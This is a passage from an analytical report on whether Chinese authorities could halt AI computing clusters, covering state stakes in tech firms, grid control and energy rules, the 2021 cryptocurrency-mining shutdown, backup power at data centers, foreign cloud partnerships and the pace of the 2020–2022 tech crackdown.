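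ByteDance is the clearest case. A fund connected to the CAC bought 1 percent of the subsidiary Beijing ByteDance Technology and gained the right to nominate one of its three directors. The fund chose Wu Shugang, a Party member. According to Asia Fund Managers, Wu has a say in the subsidiary's strategy, acquisitions and use of profits, and some control over content. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said the investments in ByteDance and Sina, which owns the social network Weibo, also let the government veto important corporate decisions.

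Such a stake can be narrow, as in Alibaba's case. In January 2023 a CAC fund took 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary separate from the group's cloud company, and the subsidiary appointed a new director. People familiar with the deal said the purpose was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser.

Party organisations are far more common than state ownership. The Party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more full members to form one, and company law requires the firm to provide the conditions it needs to operate. In a state company, the Party committee decides major questions. In a private company, the Party organisation's formal role is to promote Party policy, encourage the firm to obey the law and look after the workforce. It has no legal power to dismiss a manager or shut down a machine.

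The membership of a company's Party committee can matter, because a senior manager who is also a Party official gives Beijing a contact who can reach the engineers. In April 2018, after regulators closed one of ByteDance's apps for vulgar content, the company's founder Zhang Yiming apologised publicly and promised to strengthen its Party organisation and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. But he made those promises after a regulator had acted, so the case is weak evidence of what a Party committee could achieve by itself.

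State investors have bought much larger stakes in colocation firms. At the end of 2023, a subsidiary of Shandong Hi-Speed, a road and railway group owned by Shandong province, paid $299 million for about 42 percent of VNET. This made it the largest shareholder, with corresponding voting weight and a strong claim to a say in board appointments. It did not gain outright control, because the founder kept shares that carry extra votes. The investor also answers to Shandong, so Beijing would have to go through the province to influence VNET. Even if VNET complied, it would have only a landlord's powers over the machines its customers keep in its data centers.

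The state's last form of influence is financial. In August 2021 Reuters reported that the city of Tianjin had told the companies it controls to move their data from clouds run by private companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, to a state-backed one by the end of September 2022. Tianjin didn't accuse the providers of anything, and as a customer it has no right to give them orders, but it can take its business elsewhere. The largest Chinese banks are also state-owned, so an operator that defied Beijing might struggle to finance its next data center. These pressures take months to work, so they give managers a reason to cooperate early but are a poor way to stop a cluster that is already running.

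### Does ownership mean control?

The carriers' record is the strongest evidence against equating state ownership with control. Provincial companies have revenue targets, and local governments want data centers for the investment and jobs. A year into the 2017 clean-up, MIIT was still reminding the carriers not to supply unlicensed resellers, although the state owned them all. China Telecom is still working to coordinate its provincial and specialist companies, and China Mobile set up a new office to centralise scheduling, which suggests that headquarters did not already control everything.

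The clean-up, however, required thousands of salespeople to turn away paying customers in cases that nobody in Beijing would hear about. An instruction to idle one named cluster is much easier to check, and a manager who ignored it would probably lose his job. In Xinjiang in 2009, the carriers disconnected the whole region within about a day. A manager would more probably stall or evade the instruction than openly refuse it. He might ask for written confirmation, or report the cluster as idle while leaving a favoured customer's job running.

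State companies also accept large costs when the leadership wants something. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025), by Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda of the research organisation RAND, describes how Beijing had state companies pay for power lines from remote western provinces and compelled eastern provinces to take the electricity, whatever the local price. One 1,287-mile line took less than three years to build. The paper selects well-documented cases with a visible link to national strategy, so it may omit failures, and building a power line is a very different task from stopping a computer within the hour.

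Another objection is that the carriers' main businesses belong to listed companies, whose directors have duties to outside shareholders. China Mobile's listed company is incorporated in Hong Kong and promises to protect shareholders' legal rights. China Telecom is paying out 75 percent of its half-year profit as dividends. A director might reasonably ask whether an unexplained instruction to turn away customers is in the company's interest.

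In practice, each carrier's state parent holds most of the votes, and minority shareholders have lost money to state policy before. In March 2018 the government announced that mobile data prices would fall by at least 30 percent that year. The carriers cut their prices, and on 1 July all three abolished domestic roaming charges for data, although no one had found them in breach of any rule. China Mobile's AI computing services bring in about 1 percent of its revenue, so a halt to AI computing would cost the carriers far less than the 2018 changes did, and minority shareholders would have little to complain about afterwards.

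The objection to golden shares is harder to answer because the documented rights concern content and the business decisions of particular subsidiaries. The Irish Times notes that in many deals it is unclear what rights the government gains. A director of Beijing ByteDance Technology might help to block an acquisition, but a veto over new business decisions doesn't shut down a computing cluster that a sister company is already running.

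Golden shares probably give Beijing a channel for pressure on companies, but the pressure works because regulators can punish them. Defenders of the view that golden shares bring control can argue that access matters more than formal rights. They are probably right that the state's director hears about plans early and can pass on Beijing's wishes without a public order, and that few executives would ignore those wishes after the penalties on Alibaba and Didi. But if ByteDance stopped a training run after a private request from its state director, it would be because of what the CAC could do to its apps, and the CAC could do the same to a company in which it held no share.

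## Electricity supply and energy limits

Cutting a data center's electricity affects the machines directly, whereas golden shares and Party committees rely on people, who can stall. A grid company can disconnect ByteDance's captive data center as easily as China Telecom's, without a password or the operator's agreement.

### Who controls the supply

The NDRC writes the national rules on energy use and power rationing, provincial and city governments turn them into local plans and orders, and the grid companies physically control the supply. The central government owns State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, but the regional government owns Inner Mongolia Power Group, which serves western Inner Mongolia, including Hohhot and its large AI clusters. To cut power there, the central government would have to work through a regional government that has spent years attracting data centers.

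Electricity rationing follows the same process. For Shanghai's late 2021 rationing plan, State Grid's Shanghai company proposed the measures, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization drew up the plan, the city government approved it, and the grid company had to carry it out (*上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2021 年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知*, 2021).

The Electricity Law requires suppliers to provide continuous power while the system is working normally, and to give advance notice before interrupting it for maintenance, lawful rationing or a customer's violations. An order to cut off an AI cluster therefore needs a legal ground. The Emergency Response Law provides one for public-order incidents, and the energy rules provide others.

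### Energy review, quotas and efficiency limits

A large data center needs an energy review before construction starts. The NDRC's current measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also require a carbon emissions assessment, according to Lexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Inner Mongolia's local rules prohibit starting construction on a project that skipped or failed the review, or using one that is already built.

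A project's annual energy use determines which level of government reviews it. Zhejiang's draft rules measure this in tonnes of coal equivalent, the energy in a tonne of standard coal. Counties review projects that use 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, and cities review those that use up to 10,000. The province is responsible for larger projects but delegates those below 50,000 tonnes to the cities. The NDRC reviews projects in certain key sectors that use at least 500,000 tonnes.

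Ten thousand tonnes of coal equivalent a year is a constant supply of about 9 megawatts, enough for some 6,000 AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. The NDRC's threshold is roughly 190 megawatts if officials count the coal burned to generate the electricity, and only the largest AI campuses would reach it. The draft leaves the list of key sectors to national rules.

The review gives officials a reason to close a site that evaded it, whether or not the site sells computing. It is much less useful against an operator whose paperwork is in order. In a random online inspection of several data-center projects in December 2025, Beijing's development and reform commission recorded no violations at a computing park in Fangshan or a cloud data center run by Huitian.

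The central government has also long set provinces targets for total energy use and for energy use per unit of output, and it is now replacing these with carbon targets. A province close to its limit has a reason to refuse new data centers or tell existing ones to use less. But officials measure compliance over months or years, so the targets are a poor basis for stopping a particular cluster at short notice.

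Efficiency limits apply to sites already running. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. The national standard sets a maximum of 1.5. The Energy Conservation Law has long allowed governments to close a business that seriously exceeds its energy limit and fails to correct this by a deadline.

Officials learn a lot from enforcing these limits, as Shanghai's inspections in 2026 show. In August the city's economy and informatization commission listed 17 computing facilities for detailed inspection, along with steelworks, refineries and cement plants. It told the operators of 94 other computing facilities, each with at least 800 standard racks, to submit signed reports by 11 September on whether they had met their energy limits. The commission would then choose sites to visit.

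The two lists name individual buildings, including Tencent's AI computing center, two buildings on an Alibaba campus, two SenseTime buildings, and sites belonging to the futures exchange and a Shanghai Stock Exchange data company. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, 800 racks draw about 2 megawatts, which would supply only about 1,300 AI chips. The commission selects facilities by size and energy use, so a data center that serves only its owner can be listed even if it sells no services.

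The energy-efficiency inspections would be a slow way to halt a data center, because the commission gave operators a month to inspect their own sites. An efficient site running a dangerous model would also pass. The inspections would help a government planning a halt order by giving it a list of data centers.

### The shutdown of cryptocurrency mining in 2021

China has already used electricity to shut down one computing industry, bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that guess solutions to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find one earns new bitcoins. Electricity is their main running cost, so they gathered where it was cheap, in coal-rich Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and in Sichuan, which has abundant hydropower in the rainy season.

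Officials began by withdrawing electricity discounts. In August 2020, Inner Mongolia's industry department told the regional grid company to stop giving them to 21 Bitcoin mining farms, including one that belonged to China Telecom, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region* (2020).

In May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Over the next few weeks Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan acted against miners, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). Many in the industry expected Sichuan to be more lenient. Most of its miners used hydropower, and *China's cryptocurrency-mining crackdown spreads to Sichuan* (Shen and John, 2021) noted that coal pollution had been one of the reasons given for acting elsewhere.

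Sichuan issued its order on Friday 18 June. A translation in CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown* sets out the procedure:

1. State Grid's Sichuan branch had already identified 26 suspected mining sites, spread over 15 counties. Local governments had to close them by Sunday 20 June.
2. The province's development and reform commission would watch the sites' electricity use and report on it daily.
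3. Power companies had to search their own customer lists, cut off any miners they found at once, and report the results by 25 June.
4. Local governments had to look for further sites, close them and approve no new ones.

The grid company found the sites, disconnected them and supplied the data used to check that they stayed disconnected. Sichuan acted before the detailed national rules existed. Its order cited a provincial government meeting and the State Council committee's statement, but the NDRC and ten other authorities did not issue their joint notice on cryptocurrency mining until September.

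Local governments moved at different speeds. Some miners in the city of Ya'an had to switch off on the Thursday night, before the provincial order was public. Yet Caixin reported that Ya'an's government had promised the province only that it would eliminate Bitcoin and Ether mining within a year.

The September notice banned new mining projects and made success in stopping them part of the state's energy-saving assessments of local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The notice also imposed a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour on existing sites until they closed. Provinces could charge more, and Sichuan set 2 yuan at a time when ordinary business power there cost around 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. Forkast reported that Guizhou later applied a rate of 2 yuan retroactively to the whole period that a mining farm had operated before being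 discovered.

Even so, officials kept finding cryptocurrency miners. In October 2021 investigators in Zhejiang and Jiangsu found hundreds of them using electricity at public institutions, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) suggests. The following month the Party's discipline agency announced the expulsion of Xiao Yi, a former Jiangxi official whose offences included supporting mining companies and taking bribes, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021). In June 2022 two Shanghai commissions were still asking data-center operators to search their halls for miners and sign a pledge not to host any.

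### How much mining stopped

The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge. The later figures in the table are from Hashrate Index, a mining data service.

| Date | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | Cambridge |
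| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

Most miners join a pool, which combines their work and divides the rewards. Cambridge asked four pools where their members' machines appeared to be and assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. The pools represented about 37 percent of the world's mining power in the data up to April 2021 (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). The August sample covered 44 percent (The Block, *Latest data shows the US now leads*, 2021).

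Miners can distort the location data by using a VPN or another relay to appear to be in a different country. In August 2021 the data gave Ireland and Germany more than 4 percent of mining each, although neither had much known mining.

A second measurement, Bitcoin's total computing power, does not depend on knowing where the machines are, because it can be estimated from how quickly the network finds solutions. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell by 38 percent in June 2021, which means a very large number of machines stopped. Assuming nothing changed elsewhere, about five-sixths of China's mining went offline if the country still had its April share of 46 percent when the crackdown peaked, and nearly all of it did if that share had already fallen to 38 percent.

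The figure of zero for July and August was probably too low. China's share could hardly have climbed back to 22 percent within a month, because finding or building hidden sites on that scale takes longer. Many miners more likely kept operating and disguised their location until they felt safer, as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues. They used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

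Local interests later helped mining grow again. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) described miners in Xinjiang using power that the region could not export, and an industry source told Reuters that local governments' overbuilding of data centers had contributed. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China had about 115 exahashes per second of mining power by mid-2026, nearly four times Cambridge's figure for September 2021. Electricity use has grown much less because newer machines compute far more hashes per kilowatt-hour, but mining in China is still a substantial industry five years after the ban.

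The authorities shut down most of a dispersed, largely private industry within weeks, but failed to keep it shut in the following years. This suggests that a halt order could work quickly but might be hard to sustain.

### Why AI would be different

A large AI cluster is easier to find than a cryptocurrency mining farm and harder to restart in secret. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can split them into small groups, with fifty in a factory and fifty at a small dam. They are also easy to move. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent during the rainy season as miners trucked in equipment from Xinjiang and elsewhere. The chips in a training cluster, by contrast, need fast connections to one another, heavy cooling and several megawatts in one place. Inference is more like mining because a few servers can run a finished model by themselves.

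Higher electricity prices would deter AI companies less than they deterred cryptocurrency miners. Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour would add about $0.42 an hour to the cost of running a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts. That would hurt a company renting the chip out at $2 an hour, but many customers would pay the difference, whereas miners had no such margin.

An abrupt power cut also does more harm to an AI company than to a cryptocurrency miner. A miner loses a few moments of guessing and can resume at once, while an AI company loses unsaved training work and cuts off its users. Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor, quoted by Philpot, said that miners can power down instantly when the grid is short of power, but that AI capacity cannot yet do so. AI operators would therefore probably ask for time to shut down in an orderly way, and officials would have good reasons to grant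 it.

The largest difference is political. The September notice described mining as an industry that consumed a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy, so closing it fitted Beijing's other goals. AI is a national priority, and local governments, state carriers and the biggest private companies have invested in it. The same officials who were told to eliminate mining would have to disconnect AI projects they had promoted, and some would look for exemptions.

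Outsiders would also find it harder to check the result. AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's public data on total network computing power, so a foreign government would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence or Chinese electricity data.

### The power shortage of September 2021

Three months after the Sichuan order, local governments in about 20 provinces rationed electricity. Coal had become scarce and expensive, and price controls kept generators from passing on the cost, so many produced less. Some provinces also rationed power to meet their annual energy targets. Factories in Jiangsu and Guangdong had to close for days at a time.

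In the north-east, the power cuts spread beyond industry. Homes lost power with little or no warning, and traffic lights failed in Shenyang. At a metal-casting factory in Liaoyang, the ventilation stopped and 23 workers went to hospital with gas poisoning. Grid operators there were trying to prevent a wider blackout and had no time to choose among customers.

Officials then made the system more selective. In October, an NDRC notice raised the cap on the market price of coal-fired power from 10 to 20 percent above the official benchmark and removed it for energy-intensive companies. Under Shanghai's plan for the rest of the year, homes were never to lose power, heavy energy users were to cut back first, and companies were to reduce their consumption before any power was shut off.

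Rationing can make a data center use less electricity, but the rules might protect an AI cluster. Shanghai's plan gave priority to important users, key industries and major projects, and an AI data center could qualify as any of these. A halt order would have to override that priority, and it would be hard to justify as rationing when the grid had power to spare.

### What happens when the supply stops

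A large AI campus usually has its own substation. A dispatcher at the grid company can cut the power in seconds by opening the circuit breakers remotely. Data centers normally have two separate supplies, so the dispatcher has to cut both.

The chips do not go dark at that point. At a well-equipped site, events typically run as follows:

1. Batteries take over immediately, and the computing continues.
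2. Diesel generators start and take the load, usually within ten seconds to two minutes.
3. If the generators fail, the batteries set the deadline. China's 2017 design standard for data centers, GB 50174, calls for at least 15 minutes at top-grade sites with generators and 7 minutes at the next grade. Licensing guidance asks for 30.
4. If the generators work, fuel sets the deadline. The standard calls for 12 hours' supply at top-grade sites, or less if the operator can count on quick deliveries.

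Saving a copy of a training run usually takes minutes, so even battery power lasts long enough for a controlled shutdown if the engineers act promptly. They may have less time if the cooling pumps stop, because densely packed chips can overheat within a minute or two, and their protective circuits then switch them off.

Generators can run for weeks if fuel is delivered. For a cluster of 10,000 chips drawing 15 megawatts, they would burn about 50,000 litres of diesel in 12 hours and need roughly four road tankers a day. The operator could not hide these deliveries from the police, who could turn the tankers back at the gate. If the operator did not cooperate, a power cut would therefore take between a few minutes and about a day to stop the chips, depending on the backup. Some AI operators give their training chips little or no generator backup, because the equipment is expensive and an interrupted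 run can resume later.

Backup power supplies may improve. In September 2026, Zhao Ce, a deputy department head at MIIT, named backup power and new kinds of energy storage as priorities for joint research, the Economic Information Daily reported.

### Direct renewable supply and shared lines

Data centers are starting to take power directly from wind and solar plants over private lines. In September 2026, the State Council called for faster construction of these lines and of projects that combine power generation and storage with the users they supply. One example is a planned 26.2 billion yuan computing complex in Langfang, near Beijing. China Telecom says that clean energy supplies 98 percent of the power at a site in Zhangjiakou, though such figures can include renewable power bought through the public grid.

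Few of these sites could run without the grid. National rules from May 2025 require direct renewable supply to cover at least 30 percent of a project's electricity use, so up to 70 percent can come from elsewhere. Projects connected to the public grid can also rely on it for reliable power up to the capacity of their connection, according to GMT8 Press' *Two departments* (2025). An operator running a 15-megawatt cluster on solar power alone would need more than 200 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a single winter night.

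A site with enough wind, solar and storage could keep part of its cluster running after a grid cut, perhaps for a long time. The government would then also have to order the power plant to stop supplying the site. It did this with cryptocurrency mining in the September 2021 notice, which forbade generators, and small hydropower companies in particular, to supply miners through the grid or dedicated lines, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The underground miners' use of off-grid power suggests that small, remote plants are the hardest to police. A plant large enough for a major AI cluster is much easier to find, but if the data center's owner also owns the plant, officials may have to send someone to disconnect it.

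Shared supplies are the more common difficulty, especially in cities. A small data center may share a local line, or feeder, with a hospital, so a crew has to isolate the building instead of switching off the line. In a colocation building, an AI developer and a bank may both be tenants. The grid company cannot cut off a single tenant because it delivers power to the building as a whole. Officials would need the landlord to turn off the developer's racks, or accept that the bank's servers would go down too.

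Both problems are smaller at larger AI sites. A campus that draws 100 megawatts has its own high-voltage lines and energy review, and often a single main user. If the operator obeyed an order to shut down, State Grid's meters would record a sharp drop in consumption. The operator does not control these readings, so it could not falsify them as it could its own reports. The meters would not record any power the site drew from a private solar plant.

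## Foreign cloud providers and their Chinese partners

Amazon and Microsoft have clouds in mainland China, but Chinese companies run them. Each Chinese company holds the licence, operates the machines and signs the customer contracts, while its foreign partner supplies the technology and the brand. If MIIT wanted to halt computing in Amazon's Beijing cloud, it would send the order to Beijing Sinnet Technology, a Chinese data-center company, and would not need to contact Amazon's head office.

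These clouds probably hold only a small part of China's AI compute. None of the six clouds that cover most of the market is foreign. Sinnet's 2024 cloud revenue, which includes an advertising-software business, was 5.1 billion yuan, according to 光环新网's *2024年度财务决算报告* (2025). China Telecom earned twelve times as much from cloud services in the first half of 2026 alone. But the foreign brands are adding AI services. In 2026, Amazon's Chinese clouds had added 277 services and features by November, including a set of tools for building AI agents, according to 智东西's *亚马逊云科技宣布在华三大能力升级，进一步完善Agentic AI全栈技术能力* (2026).

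### Ownership limits

Before 2024, a company with any foreign shareholder generally could not hold an IDC licence. *Breaking barriers*, a guide by the international law firm White & Case, lists two exceptions. Qualified investors from Hong Kong and Macau could own up to half of a licence holder anywhere in the mainland. Any foreign investor could own all of a data center in the island province of Hainan that served only users there or abroad.

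White & Case's account of the limit on foreign investment is more likely to be right than Microsoft's white paper on its Chinese cloud, which gives a looser limit of 50 percent. Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits for Data Center* supports White & Case's account and explains that the 50 percent cap applies to other licences, such as those for most information services.

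Foreign firms work within the limits in two ways. Cloud providers usually license their brand and technology to a Chinese company and take their share of the revenue as fees. Foreign investors in data centers often use a variable interest entity (VIE). The investor's Chinese subsidiary owns the building and equipment and leases them to a separate, Chinese-owned company that holds the licence. Contracts give the investor control over the licence holder and much of the profit.

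A VIE can complicate a halt order because the licence holder may own almost none of the machines. MIIT could suspend the licence holder's business, but the chips would belong to the investor's subsidiary. However, that subsidiary is also a Chinese company, and the Emergency Response Law covers equipment regardless of who owns it.

### The draft cloud notice of 2016

On 24 November 2016 MIIT proposed, in a draft notice on the cloud market, strict limits on technical cooperation between licence holders and partners without a licence (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2016). The draft would have barred the foreign partner from signing contracts directly with users, and the Chinese company from selling the service under the partner's brand alone. It would also have required cloud platforms to be in China and to use MIIT-approved gateways for any connection to a foreign network.

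The comment period closed on 24 December, and MIIT does not seem to have issued a final version. Within weeks, however, it put one of the same ideas into force through its clean-up notice, which banned companies from lending out their licences under the name of technical cooperation.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Apple

| Service | Chinese operator | Buildings and machines | Administrative access |
|---|---|---|---|
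| Amazon, Beijing | Sinnet | Sinnet controls both and bought equipment from Amazon in 2017 | Sinnet runs the service; Amazon maintains the underlying technology |
| Amazon, Ningxia | NWCD | NWCD operates them | NWCD runs the service on Amazon's technology |
| Microsoft Azure | Shanghai Blue Cloud, known as 21Vianet | 21Vianet operates them; ownership of the servers is less clear | 21Vianet runs the service on technology licensed from Microsoft |
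| Apple iCloud | Guizhou-Cloud Big Data | Apple invested in a Guizhou data center; the partner's staff look after the servers | Shared; Apple says it controls the encryption keys |

Amazon authorised Sinnet to operate its Beijing cloud in July 2016, according to Marbridge Daily (2017). On 13 November 2017, seven weeks before the clean-up's licensing deadline, Sinnet announced that it would buy servers and other equipment from Amazon for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). Reuters' *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017) described the deal as the purchase of Amazon's public cloud unit in China. Amazon replied that it had sold only certain physical assets, because Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some cloud technology. AWSInsider (2017) reported that Amazon kept the intellectual property.

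Amazon opened its Ningxia cloud in 2017 with a different operator, Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD). To halt both clouds, officials would have to send orders to two companies. Neither order would affect a Chinese customer's machines in Amazon's clouds abroad. Those clouds require a separate account, according to AWS's *Amazon Web Services FAQs*.

Microsoft's partner is Shanghai Blue Cloud, which trades as 21Vianet. It belongs to VNET, the colocation group whose largest shareholder is a Shandong state company. Microsoft describes Azure in China as independently operated and physically separate from its worldwide cloud. Large customers sign their agreements with 21Vianet, which obtained the new cloud licence in August 2017, four months before the deadline. 21Vianet can suspend a website if its owner fails to register with the police within 30 days.

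Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a state-owned company under the Guizhou provincial government, has operated Apple's iCloud for mainland users since 28 February 2018. The New York Times reported in May 2021 that the company's employees physically managed the servers and that the encryption keys were in the same data centers. Apple said that it controlled the keys. Control of the keys affects who can read the data, but it would not stop the company's staff from switching off a server. Shutting down the iCloud servers would remove little AI compute, because iCloud is mainly a storage service for users' photos, messages and backups.

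### How Sinnet could carry out an order

In its customer agreement for the Beijing cloud, Sinnet (2025) describes the data-center facilities, servers, network equipment and host software as under its own control. The agreement also gives it broad rights to cut off customers. Suppose the Beijing communications administration tells Sinnet to stop a training job on 500 rented chips:

1. Sinnet looks up the customer, whose identity it had to verify before providing the service.
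2. It suspends the account. It can do this as soon as it notifies the customer, if it reasonably decides that the work breaks the law or poses a security risk.
3. Its engineers shut down the rented servers, in case the job keeps running after the customer loses access.
4. Sinnet tells NWCD about the suspension. Under Sinnet's terms, a suspension in Amazon's other Chinese cloud is a reason to suspend the customer in Beijing as well. If NWCD has the same term, the customer could lose both.

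Sinnet can also end the contract immediately to comply with "requests" from the authorities, which could include an informal telephone call. The customer then loses the usual 30 days to retrieve its data, so the saved copies of its training run could remain on Sinnet's disks, which would help keep the training halted. The customer could challenge the decision only through arbitration in Beijing, and the contract gives it no claim against Amazon.

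Sinnet has passed on official instructions before. In the summer of 2017 it told customers of Amazon's cloud to delete VPNs and similar tools, citing requests from MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Cloud Customers Are Told*. An employee said Sinnet would shut down the services of any customer it found using unapproved VPNs, Fortune (2017) reported. Amazon's spokeswoman said Sinnet was responsible for ensuring its customers obeyed local law. A halt order would follow the same route from the ministries through Sinnet to customers, although giving up a cluster is a much larger demand than deleting a VPN.

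Sinnet would have little reason to defy MIIT to protect one customer. Cloud services brought in 70 percent of its 2024 revenue, and data centers brought in most of the rest. Much of that business depends on an IDC licence, so defying the ministry could cost Sinnet most of its income.

### The 2024 pilot

In April 2024 MIIT announced a pilot that lets foreign investors wholly own data-center and cloud companies in all of Beijing and Shenzhen, nearly all of Hainan, and the Pudong and Lin-gang areas of Shanghai. The pilot also covers content delivery, internet access, online data processing and some information services.

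The company and its machines must be in the same zone, but the company can sell data-center services to customers throughout China. An investor that wants sites in both Beijing and Shanghai must therefore set up two companies and obtain two approvals. MIIT issues the approvals after a local review. White & Case expects each to last five years and to have the same legal effect as an ordinary IDC licence.

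MIIT launched the pilot in the four zones on 23 October 2024, with Tesla among the first participants, according to the Shanghai government's *Foreign access to value-added telecom services expanded* (2024). The ministry approved the first 13 companies in February 2025, four each in Beijing and Shanghai, three in Shenzhen and two in Hainan. The total had reached 166 by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026).

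The number of approved companies that run data centers is unclear, and may be very low, because the ministry's total combines them with providers of internet access and information services. The first 13 companies included Siemens, the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet and the German IT firm T-Systems. White & Case concluded from conversations with officials that most of the 13 had permission for information services and that none appeared to be a data-center operator. More companies may have joined the pilot since, but Yang Guang, an analyst at Omdia, did not expect it to have a significant effect on the domestic market. He said that competition in these services was already fierce and that the new rules applied only in the pilot zones (Jiang, 2026, *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs*).

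In October 2026 an MIIT bureau head said the ministry would study a further expansion of the pilot zones at a suitable time, 第一财经 reported. In November, MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC published a joint plan to advance the pilot in a steady and orderly way. Neither statement named a new zone or a date.

### Does full foreign ownership weaken Beijing's control?

Full foreign ownership would mostly change which company receives government orders. A foreign-owned operator in Shanghai would still be a Chinese company with machines and staff in the city, and the rule that keeps its machines in one zone would make them easier to find. It would also need MIIT's approval to sell its services, a state carrier's lines to reach its customers and State Grid's electricity to run its chips.

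The authorities can also suspend the pilot or end it early if companies in a zone often break the law, if risks increase, or if officials cannot ensure cybersecurity supervision. Morrison Foerster had not seen such a clause in earlier market openings. Suspending the pilot would be a crude way to halt one cluster, since it could affect every approved company in the zone, but the threat gives each of them a reason to cooperate.

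But Beijing would lose some of its informal influence. The state would not choose the company's managers, and the parent might keep some administrator passwords abroad. If an official phoned to ask the company to idle a cluster, the local manager might refer the request to head office. Lawyers there could ask for a written order and a legal basis, or seek help from their own government. This could delay an orderly shutdown by hours or days. But the parent could do little to prevent a shutdown if Beijing was willing to cut the electricity.

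### If the foreign firm withdraws

The partner model also gives the foreign firm and its government a way to disrupt computing in China. The US government could use export controls or sanctions to forbid Amazon from supplying software or support to Sinnet. Sinnet's customer agreement allows for such a cutoff. Sinnet normally promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important part of a service, but not if it loses the rights to the technology. It can also end a customer's contract immediately if its relationship with a supplier of software, hardware or facilities ends.

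If the foreign firms withdrew their support, the servers would probably keep running at first. Amazon's Chinese clouds use separate accounts, and Azure's equipment in China is physically separate from the rest of Microsoft's cloud. But the foreign firms still develop the software, and without their updates and engineers, security flaws would remain open and faults would take longer to fix. How long the service lasted would depend largely on whether its software needed regular contact with systems abroad. If it did, parts of the cloud might fail within days. Otherwise, a capable operator might keep it running for months, although it could be using the software without permission.

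Even if the software failed completely, the chips would still be in China. The operator could install Chinese or open-source cloud software and start using the chips again, probably with official encouragement. If the foreign firm withdrew, it could therefore interrupt a training run, but it would have no way to keep the hardware idle.

A withdrawal could also make it harder to carry out a later halt order precisely. Sinnet's engineers would normally use the cloud software to find and end one customer's job. If that software no longer worked properly, they might have to switch off whole racks, including servers running other customers' services.

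## Speed of state action in the 2020–2022 technology crackdown

The campaign that began in late 2020 and wound down in the spring of 2022 is the best evidence of how fast Beijing moves against its largest technology companies. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares, fined the online retailer Alibaba and barred the ride-hailing company Didi from signing up customers. The leadership also ordered most of the private tutoring industry out of business. None of these actions closed a data center. The fastest restrictions took effect within days, while formal decisions took months or years.

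### Timeline

| Case | Trigger | Agency and legal basis | First effect | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's share offering | Founder's speech against financial regulators, late October 2020 | Shanghai Stock Exchange, under its listing rules | Exchange suspends the listing on 3 November 2020, one day after regulators summon the founder | Fine in July 2023, about 32 months later |
| Alibaba's antitrust case | Forcing merchants to sell only on its sites | State Administration for Market Regulation, under the Anti-Monopoly Law | Raid on 24 December 2020, with no limit on the business | Fine on 10 April 2021, after 107 days |
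| Didi's data case | New York listing on 30 June 2021, despite a request to wait | CAC, under the National Security Law and Cybersecurity Law | New registrations stop on 2 July, after two days; app stores must drop the app on 4 July, after four | Fine on 21 July 2022, 384 days after the review opened |
| Tutoring ban | Official concern about costs to parents and pressure on pupils | General offices of the Party and the State Council, in a policy document | Ban on new companies from 24 July 2021 | Existing companies must become non-profit by the end of 2021, about five months later |
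| Alibaba Cloud's suspension | Late report of a software flaw | MIIT, under a two-day reporting rule | Press reports the suspension on 22 December 2021, 13 days after MIIT learns of the flaw | None published |

Ant Group's initial public offering, worth about $35 billion, would have been the largest in the world. On Monday 2 November 2020, the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma (Fortune, 2020). On Tuesday, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, which was due on Thursday. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange cited the summons and a change in financial regulation, and said that Ant might no longer qualify to list. The Hong Kong exchange halted its half of the sale without comment, according to Yicai Global's *Bourses Halt Ant's Blockbuster IPO Days Before Trading Debut*.

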